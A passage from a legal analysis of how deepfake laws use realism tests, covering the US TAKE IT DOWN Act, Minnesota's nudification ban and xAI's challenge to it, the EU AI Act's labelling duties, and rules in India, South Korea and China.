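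Obscenity law also has a gap, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. In *United States v. Anderegg*, one of the first federal prosecutions over AI-generated images of this kind, a Wisconsin judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession charge in February 2025. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

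In *Ashcroft*, nobody had challenged the part of the 1996 law that covered pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears in a sexual scene, and the Court left it in place. Kennedy noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for one such picture. The judges accepted that no child had taken part in the scene and applied strict scrutiny, but they held that protecting the child shown from lasting harm was a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it.

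*Anderson* is a better foundation for laws on sexual deepfakes than the 2003 wording because it is based on the injury to an identifiable person instead of a viewer's mistake. But the victim in *Anderson* was a minor, and courts have long allowed governments to restrict more speech to protect children than to protect adults.

### The federal offences of 2025

The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act created separate offences for publishing real intimate images and for publishing digital forgeries. The forgery offences differ by the age of the person shown.

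| | Forgery of an adult | Forgery of a minor |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowingly publishes it | Knowingly publishes it, intending to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor or to arouse anyone sexually |
| Harm | Publisher intended harm, or publication caused it | No separate requirement |
| Consent | Prosecutors must prove there was none | Irrelevant |
| Matter of public concern | Outside the offence | No exception |
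| Longest prison term for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest prison term for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

Harm to an adult can be psychological, financial or reputational. An image can cause psychological harm even if nobody believes it is real, so Congress recognised the injury that victims suffer from a known fake. But a court considers harm only if the image first meets the realism test, and an image that devastated its victim could fail that test.

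The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress, notes that the act does not define "knowingly" or "publish". Someone might repost a forgery honestly believing it is a real leaked photograph. If "knowingly" requires him to know that the image is forged, his mistake gives him a defence to the forgery charge, and more people can truthfully raise that defence as forgeries become more convincing. A court could remove the defence by requiring him to know only that he was publishing an intimate image of the person depicted.

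The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might not apply the word "publish" to an image sent to one person in a private message. That reading would exclude a common kind of abuse, in which someone sends the fake only to the victim's partner or employer. At least one federal court has interpreted the word more broadly, in a case about Twitter's direct messages.

Two other elements fit real photographs better than fakes. The first is that the forgery must show something the person did not voluntarily expose in a public or commercial setting. If an actress once appeared nude in a film, a defendant might argue that she has already exposed her body commercially and that a forged nude shows nothing new, but she never exposed herself in the scene the forgery shows. The public-concern element is similarly hard to apply. A fake video of a senator in bed with a lobbyist shows something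 that would concern the public if it had happened, and a court would have to decide whether an invented event can be a matter of public concern.

For minors, the act excludes images that already qualify as child pornography or as obscene depictions under the older statutes, which carry much heavier sentences. The new offence therefore mainly covers nude images of minors that don't meet those definitions.

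Prosecutors may use the act for years without getting a ruling on what "indistinguishable" means. Most federal defendants plead guilty and so give up the chance to argue that a reasonable person would have spotted the fake. Prosecutors can also choose cases with photorealistic, unlabelled images, where nobody would bother to argue the point.

### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The person does not have to state whether the image is real or synthetic, or how convincing it is.

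It isn't certain that this duty covers deepfakes. The removal rules refer only to an "intimate visual depiction", not to a "digital forgery". The Congressional Research Service sets out two possible readings. Congress used both terms in the criminal offences, so a court might conclude that they mean different things and that platforms need to remove only real images. Or a court might conclude that the duty covers deepfakes too, because the act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, and the headings of the offences add the word "authentic" for real images.

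The reading that includes deepfakes is more convincing. If "intimate visual depiction" by itself covers synthetic images, then the realism test in the definition of a digital forgery does not apply to removal. A platform might have to remove a labelled or implausible fake even though nobody could be convicted for posting it.

The same breadth creates a risk for political art. The removal rules have no exception for matters of public concern and no way for the person who posted an image to object. Platforms that remove an apparently unlawful image in good faith are protected from liability even if it turns out to be lawful, while those that leave it up risk enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. A platform with 48 hours to decide therefore has good reason to remove a satirical nude of a president without much review.

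The FTC treats a failure to comply reasonably as an unfair or deceptive business practice. A case against a platform would mostly concern whether it had a working process and met the deadline, so the FTC could enforce the duty without deciding how real an image looked.

### Harm when nobody is fooled

Critics of realism tests argue that deception is the wrong thing to measure in a sexual image. Testimony to Minnesota legislators in February 2026 supports them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the testimony of three women. A man they knew had turned photographs of them, and of more than 80 others, into pornography. One woman missed two months of work and went into debt. Another was afraid to leave her house for weeks, and still looks around restaurants wondering who knows. The third was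 six months pregnant, and her doctors worried about her.

The man and the women all knew the images were fake, and none of these injuries depended on a stranger mistaking a picture for a real photograph. Still, realism was part of what frightened the women. One said "convincing" images of her would be online forever, and another expected to have to tell employers about hers when she applied for jobs.

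A sexual deepfake can injure the person it depicts in at least two ways. Other people may believe she posed for it, which damages her reputation. It also uses her face and body as sexual material without her permission, which is degrading whatever people believe. A realism test fits the damage to reputation fairly well, but it fits the degradation only to the extent that a lifelike picture feels worse than a crude one.

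A realistic fake probably does feel worse than a crude or labelled one, but the testimony cannot show how much worse, because the witnesses, who all supported a particular bill, described only realistic images. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, most people who watched a fake confession still relied on it after a warning, which suggests that a label may not even prevent the damage to reputation.

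As generators improve, a realism requirement excludes far fewer victims than it did in 2019, when it could exclude a clumsy but hurtful face swap. The same change threatens satirists under election law, but for sexual images it mostly helps the people the law is meant to protect.

However good the software gets, a harmful image could still fall outside the definition if it is labelled as AI-generated or shows an impossible scene. The publisher can choose to do either. A man who wants to humiliate a former colleague could add the label, or set the scene on the Moon, and still humiliate her almost as much.

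### Three ways to treat a label

Legislators disagree about whether labelling a fake should exempt it. Louisiana's definition excludes clearly labelled media. Florida's 2022 law on altered sexual depictions covers a "realistic version" of an identifiable person, and a disclaimer in the picture is no defence. Under the DEFIANCE bill, which the U.S. Senate passed in July 2024 and again in January 2026, courts would have to disregard any label, accompanying information or setting that suggests the image is fake.

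The table applies these texts and the federal offence to a synthetic nude of the former colleague, assuming all other conditions are met.

| Version of the image | Louisiana | Florida | DEFIANCE bill | TAKE IT DOWN Act offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic, no label | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "AI-generated" across the picture | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
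| "AI-generated" in a caption beside it | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Photorealistic, but set on the Moon | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| Cartoon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Louisiana's rule makes sense for a fake speech, because a viewer who understands that the speech never happened has lost little. For a sexual image, the rule lets the publisher remove the victim's protection by labeling the image as fake. Florida's rule fits the injury better and still excludes cartoons. Its word "realistic" can describe how the person looks, so a court does not have to decide whether anyone would believe the scene took place.

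The Moon picture is a harder case under the DEFIANCE bill. The bill's clause on labels and setting concerns how someone discloses an image, and does not clearly cover an impossible scene within the image. A court could still find that the scene made the image distinguishable from an authentic one.

Automatic labelling would make a disclaimer defence much more damaging. If every popular generator printed a small "AI" mark on its output, and that mark took an image outside the definition, the law would exempt nearly everything made with those generators, including pictures whose makers had never thought about labels. Only people who removed the mark would be at risk, and although punishing them might be useful, Congress described a different offence.

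### What the federal act's silence permits

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause on labels, and Mohlin infers that a label would probably take an image outside the Act's definition. This inference has some support, because Florida's legislators and the sponsors of the DEFIANCE bill thought a clause on labels was worth writing, which suggests that the question is open without one. Courts also apply a "rule of lenity" to criminal statutes, resolving real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service mentions this rule when discussing the word "publish", and a defendant could also invoke it over labels.

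But the DEFIANCE bill was separate legislation, not a draft of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Legislators may not have considered copying its clause into the Act, whereas striking the clause from a draft would have been a choice. The clause may also have been in the DEFIANCE bill only to remove doubt.

Prosecutors might argue that the act covers labelled fakes because its detailed list of exceptions omits them. The exceptions include police investigations, medical teaching, good-faith reports of abuse and people who publish images of themselves. The omission supports the prosecutors' argument less than it seems to, because exceptions matter only for images that meet the definition, and the dispute is about whether a labelled image meets it.

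The act's own words are a better guide. Under them, a reasonable person must view the intimate visual depiction "as a whole". In ordinary English, a caption, a hashtag or the name of a website, such as "Celebrity Fakes", is not part of a picture, so it should make no difference. A banner printed across the picture is part of it and gives the defendant a real argument, although the court could answer it by comparing the fake with an authentic photograph that carries the same banner.

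The act does not mention disclaimers, so it leaves room for a narrow defence based on them, but judges have good reason to reject even that. Under the act, psychological harm is enough for a conviction, and a disclaimer does little to prevent that harm. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence from the DEFIANCE bill.

### What the realism condition protects

A defender of the condition would reply that its purpose is to keep criminal law away from drawings, caricatures and other art that nobody could confuse with a photograph, not to measure harm. Cartoonists have drawn rulers naked for centuries, usually without their consent. If the federal offence covered any sexual depiction made with software, a caricature of a naked president drawn on a tablet would be legal only if a jury accepted that it involved a matter of public concern or did no harm.

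The realism condition is also part of the constitutional argument for these laws. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to a state law against sharing real intimate images without consent and upheld it. Such laws protect privacy, and a fake does not reveal a private fact about anyone's body. But a fake that viewers cannot tell from a photograph harms the person in it much as a stolen photograph would, because she has to live with other people seeing what looks like her body. An obvious fake is closer to an insult, and *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* protects even very cruel insults to public figures.

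This reply is persuasive about drawings but much less so about photorealistic art. As with election satire, the realism condition protects only work that looks made by hand, so a satirist who generates a lifelike picture of a half-naked politician has to rely on the public-concern element.

Legislatures could exclude drawings by name, as Congress did in 2003. This would protect cartoonists just as well, and courts would not have to decide what viewers believe or could detect. Some cases, such as computer animation, would still be borderline, but judges would be classifying a style of picture instead of predicting a reaction. Legislatures can also list what an image must depict, but that approach needs its own safeguards for art.

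### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has shifted its focus from the people who publish these images to the companies whose software makes them. Its 2026 law, House File 1606, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. Lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The office cites an estimate that Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared on X, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

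Nudifying a picture means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not. The image must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the part belongs to the person shown. Legislators took the phrase almost unchanged from the state's earlier deepfake laws, but here the viewer's belief is about a body part rather than an event.

The belief is also more hypothetical than in the earlier laws. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports xAI's complaint that the law imposes strict liability, so a company is liable once a user makes a covered image, whatever the company knew or intended. At that moment the only viewer may be the user, who knows the image is fake because he asked for it. The court would have to imagine a different viewer who did not know this.

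State lawyers defend this by arguing that the injury to dignity happens when the software creates the image, before anyone shares it. If they are right, the injury does not depend on how a hypothetical viewer would react, so it is odd that the law requires realism. The requirement makes more sense as a limit that helps the law survive a court challenge.

The state's lawyers used it this way when they argued that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire", relying on the same theory and the same 2025 ruling as in the defence of Minnesota's election law. But when xAI gave the example of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman, the state answered that people could still make such a picture with a program like Photoshop. That answer conflicts with the claim of a full exemption, because satirists would not need a different tool if the law exempted all satire.

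The wording makes the state's position on satire harder to defend, because the definition applies to the body part shown rather than the whole scene. A viewer may know that a politician never fought in a boxing ring and still assume that the chest in the picture looks roughly like his. Minnesota law also defines intimate parts broadly enough to include the inner thigh and the breast, and Fortune (2026) reports xAI's objection that the definition covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. The state replied that a swimmer who chooses to wear a brief swimsuit differs from a clothed person whom software puts in one. This reply addresses the concern about dignity well but doesn't resolve the problem with satire.

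Labels could cause more trouble for the state. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit held that a video fell outside Minnesota's election law, whose definition uses nearly the same phrase, because its title included the word "parody". An AI company could print "AI-generated" on every image and argue that no reasonable person would believe the body was real. The state could answer that users can crop out the label, or that a label supplied by the software should not count. Legislators could have avoided the problem by copying Florida's clause on disclaimers.

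### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. According to Fortune, the complaint objects that companies get no protection for good-faith efforts to block such images, and that the law applies even when the person shown consented or made the image herself. The state replied that a consenting adult can take an ordinary nude photograph.

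The state's main constitutional argument was that the law regulates what a tool can do, not speech. The state compared nudification software to lock picks and programs that break copy protection. The comparison is strained because nobody can tell whether the software violates the law without looking at the picture it made and asking how a viewer would understand it. A court that saw the law as content-based would apply strict scrutiny.

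Even then the state has a stronger case than California or Hawaii had for their election laws. xAI accepted that Minnesota has a compelling interest in preventing these images. The Constitution does not protect much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of real children. xAI pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a less restrictive alternative. The state answered that the federal act works only after someone has published an image and the victim has found it, and that more than half of victims do not know who is responsible.

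In a statement filed on 18 August, the U.S. Justice Department took no position on whether to block Minnesota's law. According to Constantin, the department argued that the law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law while the case continued. Frank (2026), in *Order*, denied an emergency request on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. He cited the earlier ruling against Kohls and Franson, who had also waited too long. On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). He did not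 assess whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so he did not need to interpret the reasonable-person wording.

Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that by then xAI had responded to the law by disabling nudification for users in the state. The company also said that its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. This information comes from xAI, which wanted to show that the law was a burden, but it suggests that a rule aimed at the tool can prevent some images that a rule aimed at publishers would reach only after publication. The extra moderation may also have blocked harmless edits.

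xAI appealed on the day of the September ruling. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, citing CBS Minnesota. The judges may have doubted the law's constitutionality or disagreed with Frank about the delay. Either way, they have not ruled on whether a realism test can narrow a ban on software enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

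## Laws that require labels: the European Union and Asia

Minnesota's nudification law forbids software from making certain images, whereas the European Union, India, South Korea and China rely more on labels. A company there may usually publish a synthetic video of a real person if it tells viewers the video is synthetic. Except in China, realism largely determines which media need a visible label. An overly broad definition harms each publisher less under a labeling law, because adding a caption is easier than defending a lawsuit. But labeling laws apply to far more material, including advertisements, corporate videos and product pictures that no election law would cover.

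Unnecessary labels also make the necessary ones less useful. Suppose a website carries 1,000 AI-generated pictures, 20 of which would mislead someone. If only 100 of the pictures look real, including those 20, a rule that requires labels on realistic pictures gives a useful warning, because one in five labelled pictures is misleading. If all 1,000 look real, the same rule requires labels on all of them, and only one in fifty is misleading. The labels are still accurate, but readers have less reason to pay attention to them.

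Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, raised a similar concern in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warning that too many overlapping labels would make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has an interest in fewer labels because it would have to apply many of them, but the objection gets stronger as more output looks real.

### The European definition, phrase by phrase

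Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, audio clip or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads each phrase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

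Resemblance requires a high degree of similarity, but not an exact copy. The list of things a fake can resemble covers much more than American laws do, since those mostly concern identifiable people. It includes objects, so an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deep fake.

The European Commission interprets "existing" to cover anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A lifelike portrait of an invented woman can therefore qualify as a deepfake. This reading suits the purpose of the rule, since an invented eyewitness can deceive people as well as a fake of a real one. But it strains the ordinary meaning of "existing", which seems to require that a fake copy something real, and it means the word excludes little besides impossible scenes, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

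The mayor's announcement on the Moon is harder to classify. The Commission excludes scenes that defy nature and have "no potential to mislead", but her statement about the hospital might still mislead someone.

### Who "a person" is, and what "truthful" adds

The Act does not describe the "person" to whom a deep fake must appear authentic. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, cite an argument that this makes the definition considerably broader than one based on an average person, because some images might convince children but not adults. They consider it unclear how much background knowledge the person should have.

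The European Commission has since rejected the average person as the standard. A publisher must consider everyone it can reasonably expect to reach, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. Content may count as a deepfake if it would falsely appear authentic to that part of the audience. The drafters could have based the definition on a more careful person, as they did in the rule for chatbots. Under Article 50, a chatbot doesn't have to be identified as AI when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

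Growing public scepticism would therefore narrow the European definition less, because a fake that no longer convinced a reasonable person could still fool some of its foreseeable viewers. The definition also covers more fakes from the start, since even fairly crude ones fool some people.

Context can still take a realistic clip outside the definition. Besides photorealism, the European Commission considers where the content will appear and what its audience expects. Cinema audiences do not expect a battle scene to be a recording, so ordinary special effects are unlikely to make a film a deep fake, though a fully AI-generated actor or a digital copy of a dead one probably would.

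The same reasoning could apply to an app that shows only AI videos. Its users expect every clip to be synthetic, so a publisher might argue that none falsely appears authentic. If someone else copies a clip to a news feed, it appears there without a label. The Commission does not expect publishers to plan for sharing beyond their reasonably foreseeable audience, although a publisher could often foresee that a striking clip would spread.

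Content can also qualify as a deepfake by falsely appearing "truthful", because the definition joins that word to "authentic" with "or". The Commission takes authenticity to concern where content came from and how it was made, and truthfulness to concern whether what it represents is correct.

An unlabelled re-enactment of what the mayor really said therefore qualifies, because it falsely appears to be a recording. An invented announcement captioned "reconstruction" can also qualify, because its content can falsely appear truthful. A definition limited to fake recordings would not cover it. The word "truthful" would matter more if people stopped assuming that videos were recordings but still believed their content.

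Content can be a deep fake under the Act even if its publisher does not intend to deceive anyone. The definition must also refer to how content appears without the label that the Act requires. Otherwise a clear label would stop the content from appearing authentic, so it would no longer be a deep fake and would no longer need a label.

### Marks, labels and satire

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* imposes two duties. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own name, must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a mark that software can read. Deployers, who use those systems, must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. Only the deployer's duty depends on realism, so a generated cartoon dragon needs the machine-readable mark but no visible label.

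Deployers must give people clear notice by the time they first see or hear the content. They cannot rely on the hidden mark, because viewers would need software to find it. A notice at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join halfway through.

The duty to disclose deep fakes visibly is lighter for content in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". Deployers must still disclose that the content contains a deep fake, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. In the United States, by contrast, judges struck down California's compulsory labels on satire.

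A clip can be both evidently satirical and authentic in appearance, largely because "a person" has a broad meaning. A joke can be evident from its style and setting and still fool some of the people who see it. But the European Commission does not treat work as evidently satirical if its nature is unclear to its audience. Parody that works by first passing for the real thing may therefore need the full label, which would harm that kind of joke the most. The Commission also wants the full label on clips that both inform and entertain.

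Many people who spread political fakes have no duty to label them. Article 50 does not apply to someone using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission's examples of such use include deepfakes that individuals post on social media. The labelling duty also does not apply to someone who only shares a clip that another person made.

Under these rules, Christopher Kohls would probably be a deployer if he regularly earned money from his parodies. Mary Franson, who reposted one without its label, would not be a deployer, because she did not use the AI system. An opponent's campaign that generated the mayor's hospital video would probably have to label it, but a supporter who made the same video at home as a hobby probably would not. These exclusions apply however realistic the fake is.

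### The code of practice and the dates

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

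Deep fakes generated before 2 August do not need labels retroactively. The European Commission adds that earlier AI-written text on public matters needs a label if someone publishes it after that date, but it does not say the same of deep fakes. A campaign could therefore argue that a video it generated in July needs no label even if it first appears in December.

The European Commission released its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, and by 5 November its web page offered them in the EU's other languages. The guidelines accompany the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and which was published on 10 June. One part of the code covers machine-readable marks, and another covers visible labels, with an optional EU icon.

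Companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories must still judge for themselves whether a particular picture is a deep fake.

### A group photograph made from several frames

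Phone cameras show how hard that judgement can be. Google's "Best Take" feature takes a quick series of group photographs and lets the user replace a face in one with the same person's face from another, so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. Every face is real and everyone was there, but the group never looked like that at any one moment.

Meding and Sorge conclude that such a picture "may well constitute a deep fake", although an average viewer would probably still call it authentic because the smile existed within seconds of the rest of the scene. The feature can draw on frames up to ten seconds apart, which is long enough for a mood to change. Someone may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at their expense, and the finished picture would show them enjoying the joke.

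The machine-readable marking duty has an exception for "standard editing", and Meding and Sorge asked whether it covers Best Take. Photographers have long combined frames, merging exposures to show detail in dark and bright areas and joining pictures taken seconds apart into panoramas. Best Take differs because it selectively changes one part of the picture, a person's expression. Meding and Sorge therefore doubted that the exception covered every use of the feature.

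The European Commission later took a similar view by listing face replacement among the changes that require a machine-readable mark. But it disregards cosmetic adjustments and other changes that have little effect on a viewer's judgement when deciding what counts as a deep fake. The table shows how this approach applies to increasingly serious changes.

| What the software does | What it changes | Deep fake? |
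|---|---|---|
| Merges exposures to brighten dark areas | Light and detail | No |
| Joins frames into a panorama | Width of the view | Usually not |
| Replaces a blink with open eyes from a second earlier | A momentary expression | Probably not |
| Replaces a hurt look with an earlier smile | How the person reacted | Probably |
| Adds a person who was absent | Who was there | Yes, if it looks real |

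On a strict reading of "authentic", a group photograph becomes a deep fake as soon as one face is replaced, because it no longer records a single moment. A better test is whether the change misleads viewers about something they would use the photograph to find out. Most people look at a family portrait to see who came and whether they were happy, so replacing a face to remove a blink would pass this test. The test is hard to apply because the phone performs the same operation whether or not the change misleads. The software may have no information about why a face was changed, and a later viewer may not know either.

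The duty to label also depends on who uses the picture. Parents who make the composite for a family album don't have to label it, whatever it shows. A wedding photographer who sells it might have to, and so might a newspaper that prints it to show how ministers reacted to a speech. In each case, the company that supplies the feature still has to mark the file.

European authorities might agree with Zachary Norton, the lawyer for California's regulator, that a campaign mailer needs no label when AI has only slightly changed a candidate's smile. They could call the change cosmetic, but would first have to consider what voters would infer from the smile.

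Samsung's moon photographs are an easier case. Some of its phones recognise the moon and add detail that the sensor did not capture. Meding and Sorge regard the result as authentic because it shows the moon as it really looks. A photograph could be a deep fake if the phone mistook another object for the moon and added craters to it.

Meding and Sorge also found a problem in the wording of the marking exception, which covers AI systems that do not substantially alter "the input data" or its meaning. They added a small pistol to a picture of a person's hand, and separately made a change to the brightness around the hand that viewers would hardly notice. The two edits were the same size when measured by the average difference between pixels. A company could therefore argue that adding the pistol was a small change to the data and needed no mark. The Commission's guidelines counter this argument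 by treating an edit as substantial when it affects the content's meaning, but Meding and Sorge's proposal to delete the words about input data would have removed the argument altogether.

### India and South Korea

India's government amended its rules for online services in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real, authentic or true. The material must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as indistinguishable from a real one. The definition combines belief wording with indistinguishability wording. Unlike the European definition, it covers only people and events, so a realistic picture of a product alone would probably fall outside it.

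Services that let users create such material must label it prominently and embed lasting information about its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label the uploads they confirm are synthetic. An earlier draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the final rules dropped that minimum.

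The Indian rules exclude good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning of the original. The blink in the group photograph would probably qualify for this exclusion, but the hurt look might not. Labelling unlawful material does not make it lawful, so services must still act against content such as non-consensual intimate images and false electronic documents, even when it is labelled.

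Platforms have to check what users tell them about their uploads, and a definition that depends on realism can make this difficult. Detection software can suggest that a file is synthetic, but it is not designed to determine whether people would perceive the file as real. A platform handling millions of uploads therefore has good reason to label everything its software detects, whether or not it looks real. In practice, the duty to label would then depend on whether a file was synthetic, even if the definition also requires realism.

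South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires two levels of disclosure. Companies that offer generative AI must indicate that its output is AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, they must do so in a way that people can clearly recognise. As in Europe, artistic works can carry the notice in a form that does not interfere with enjoying them.

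Under official guidance, an animation can carry an invisible mark, while a lifelike fake needs a notice that people can see or hear. The duty applies to companies that provide AI products and services, so a film studio that only uses such a product has no duty to label. Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

The Korean phrase resembles the American word "indistinguishable" but sets a lower threshold, since a fake can be hard to distinguish from a recording without being impossible to distinguish. The viewers tested by Xue and colleagues did somewhat better than guessing, which suggests that the average clip was hard to distinguish but not indistinguishable.

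South Korea's election law uses the same phrase in a much harsher rule. It bans fakes that are hard to distinguish from reality in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, and requires labels on them at other times. A company that misjudges whether a clip fits that description may therefore face a modest fine under the other law, while a campaigner who makes the same mistake may go to prison under this one. Courts have good reason to read the phrase more narrowly in criminal cases, although the shared wording makes that awkward.

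### China's duty to label generation itself

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, define synthetic content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information generated or synthesised with AI. The definition does not mention a viewer or require a resemblance to anything real, so it covers AI-generated cartoons as well as forged speeches.

Providers must put information about the content's origin in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. Many services must also add a label that people can see or hear. An earlier regulation lists these services, which include those that imitate human conversation, clone voices, generate or swap faces, and create lifelike scenes. It describes them as services that might confuse the public, so preventing deception is part of the reason for the label. But the duty to add the label depends mainly on the type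 of service, so officials do not have to decide whether a particular picture fooled anyone.

Platforms must look for the metadata when users upload files, and users must declare any AI content they publish. Platforms label content as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of generation. These three levels suit content whose origin is often uncertain, because they show doubt that a simple choice between labelled and unlabelled would hide.

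The Chinese approach avoids most arguments about parody, labels and the reasonable person. But it also covers a great deal of harmless material, such as a cartoon rabbit that would deceive nobody even without a label. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A dishonest user could leave that copy unlabelled and strip out the metadata to make it harder to trace.

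### Which duties would change if everything looked real

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page justifies the European rules partly on the grounds that AI content is getting harder to tell from authentic content. That trend would greatly extend some of the duties and leave others unchanged.

| Duty | What triggers it | If all output looked real |
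|---|---|---|
| EU, machine-readable mark | Generation or substantial alteration | No change |
| EU, visible label | False appearance to part of the foreseeable audience | Would cover most plausible scenes that professionals publish |
| India, label and origin data | Looks real and shows a person or event | Would cover most such material |
| South Korea, general notice | Generation | No change |
| South Korea, clear notice | Hard to distinguish from reality | Would cover most output |
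| China, metadata | Generation | No change |
| China, visible label | Mainly the type of service | Little change |

Users could still ask for cartoons, which would stay outside the European, Indian and stricter Korean duties. For photographic pictures and cloned voices, those duties would come close to China's. European publishers could still rely on context, as film-makers do, but they would have to defend that judgement to a regulator. Many would find it easier to label everything, which would produce the flood of labels that Massin warned of.

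Widespread disbelief would not affect South Korea's labeling duty, which, like the American indistinguishability wording, does not depend on what viewers believe. It could weaken India's duty if officials decided that people no longer perceived synthetic clips as real. In Europe it would matter mainly where a whole audience had come to expect synthetic material, because the Commission takes into account the viewers who are easiest to fool.

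None of these changes would make a hoaxer more likely to add a label. Honest companies would label more of their output, and people who grew used to seeing those labels might trust an unlabelled fake more than they do now. Machine-readable marks offer some protection because the software adds them whether or not the user is honest, but they work only if they survive copying and the platform checks for them.

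## Other ways to draft the definition

Some labelling duties depend on how software made a file, not on how real it looks, so better generators would leave them unchanged. Legislators could define deepfakes the same way in laws that punish people. They could also base the definition on whose pictures went into the fake, what it shows, whether the person shown agreed to it, what harm its maker could foresee, or what specific false claim it conveys.

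Mohlin sorted American laws on synthetic sexual images along similar lines, by whether they rely on the word "deepfake", how someone made the image, what it depicts or how realistic it is. Several laws combine these. The word alone is a poor basis for a crime because it comes from "deep learning", the kind of AI behind most generators. A defendant who pasted a face onto a body with Photoshop could argue that the result is not a deepfake.

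### The software or the source pictures

Delaware's law on sexual images covers pictures made with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". Adversarial networks were the main method behind early deepfakes, but diffusion models are now the leading one. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific one beside it, so Mohlin expects a court to limit "other digital technology" to deep learning, which would include diffusion models but leave out a skilful Photoshop forgery. A court could instead give the words their ordinary meaning, which would cover the forgery too. The legislature could have avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the reference to adversarial networks.

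Indiana avoided this by covering images "created or modified" with a computer program, AI, an app or "other digital editing tools". That wording is likely to cover any new generator, but it also covers digital drawings. In 1984 *The Nation* printed a David Levine cartoon that commented on Henry Kissinger's foreign policy by showing him naked and having sex with a globe in human form. Mohlin concludes that the cartoon would be illegal under Indiana's definition if Levine had drawn it on a computer.

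Broad wording does less damage in a law on sexual images than it would in an election law. Indiana's offence covers only explicit pictures, so it doesn't apply to a brightened holiday photograph, whatever software the owner used. An election law with the same definition would cover nearly every campaign photograph, because phones and editing programs process them all. It would cover a larger share of photographs each year as AI spreads into ordinary cameras, even if nobody made more fakes.

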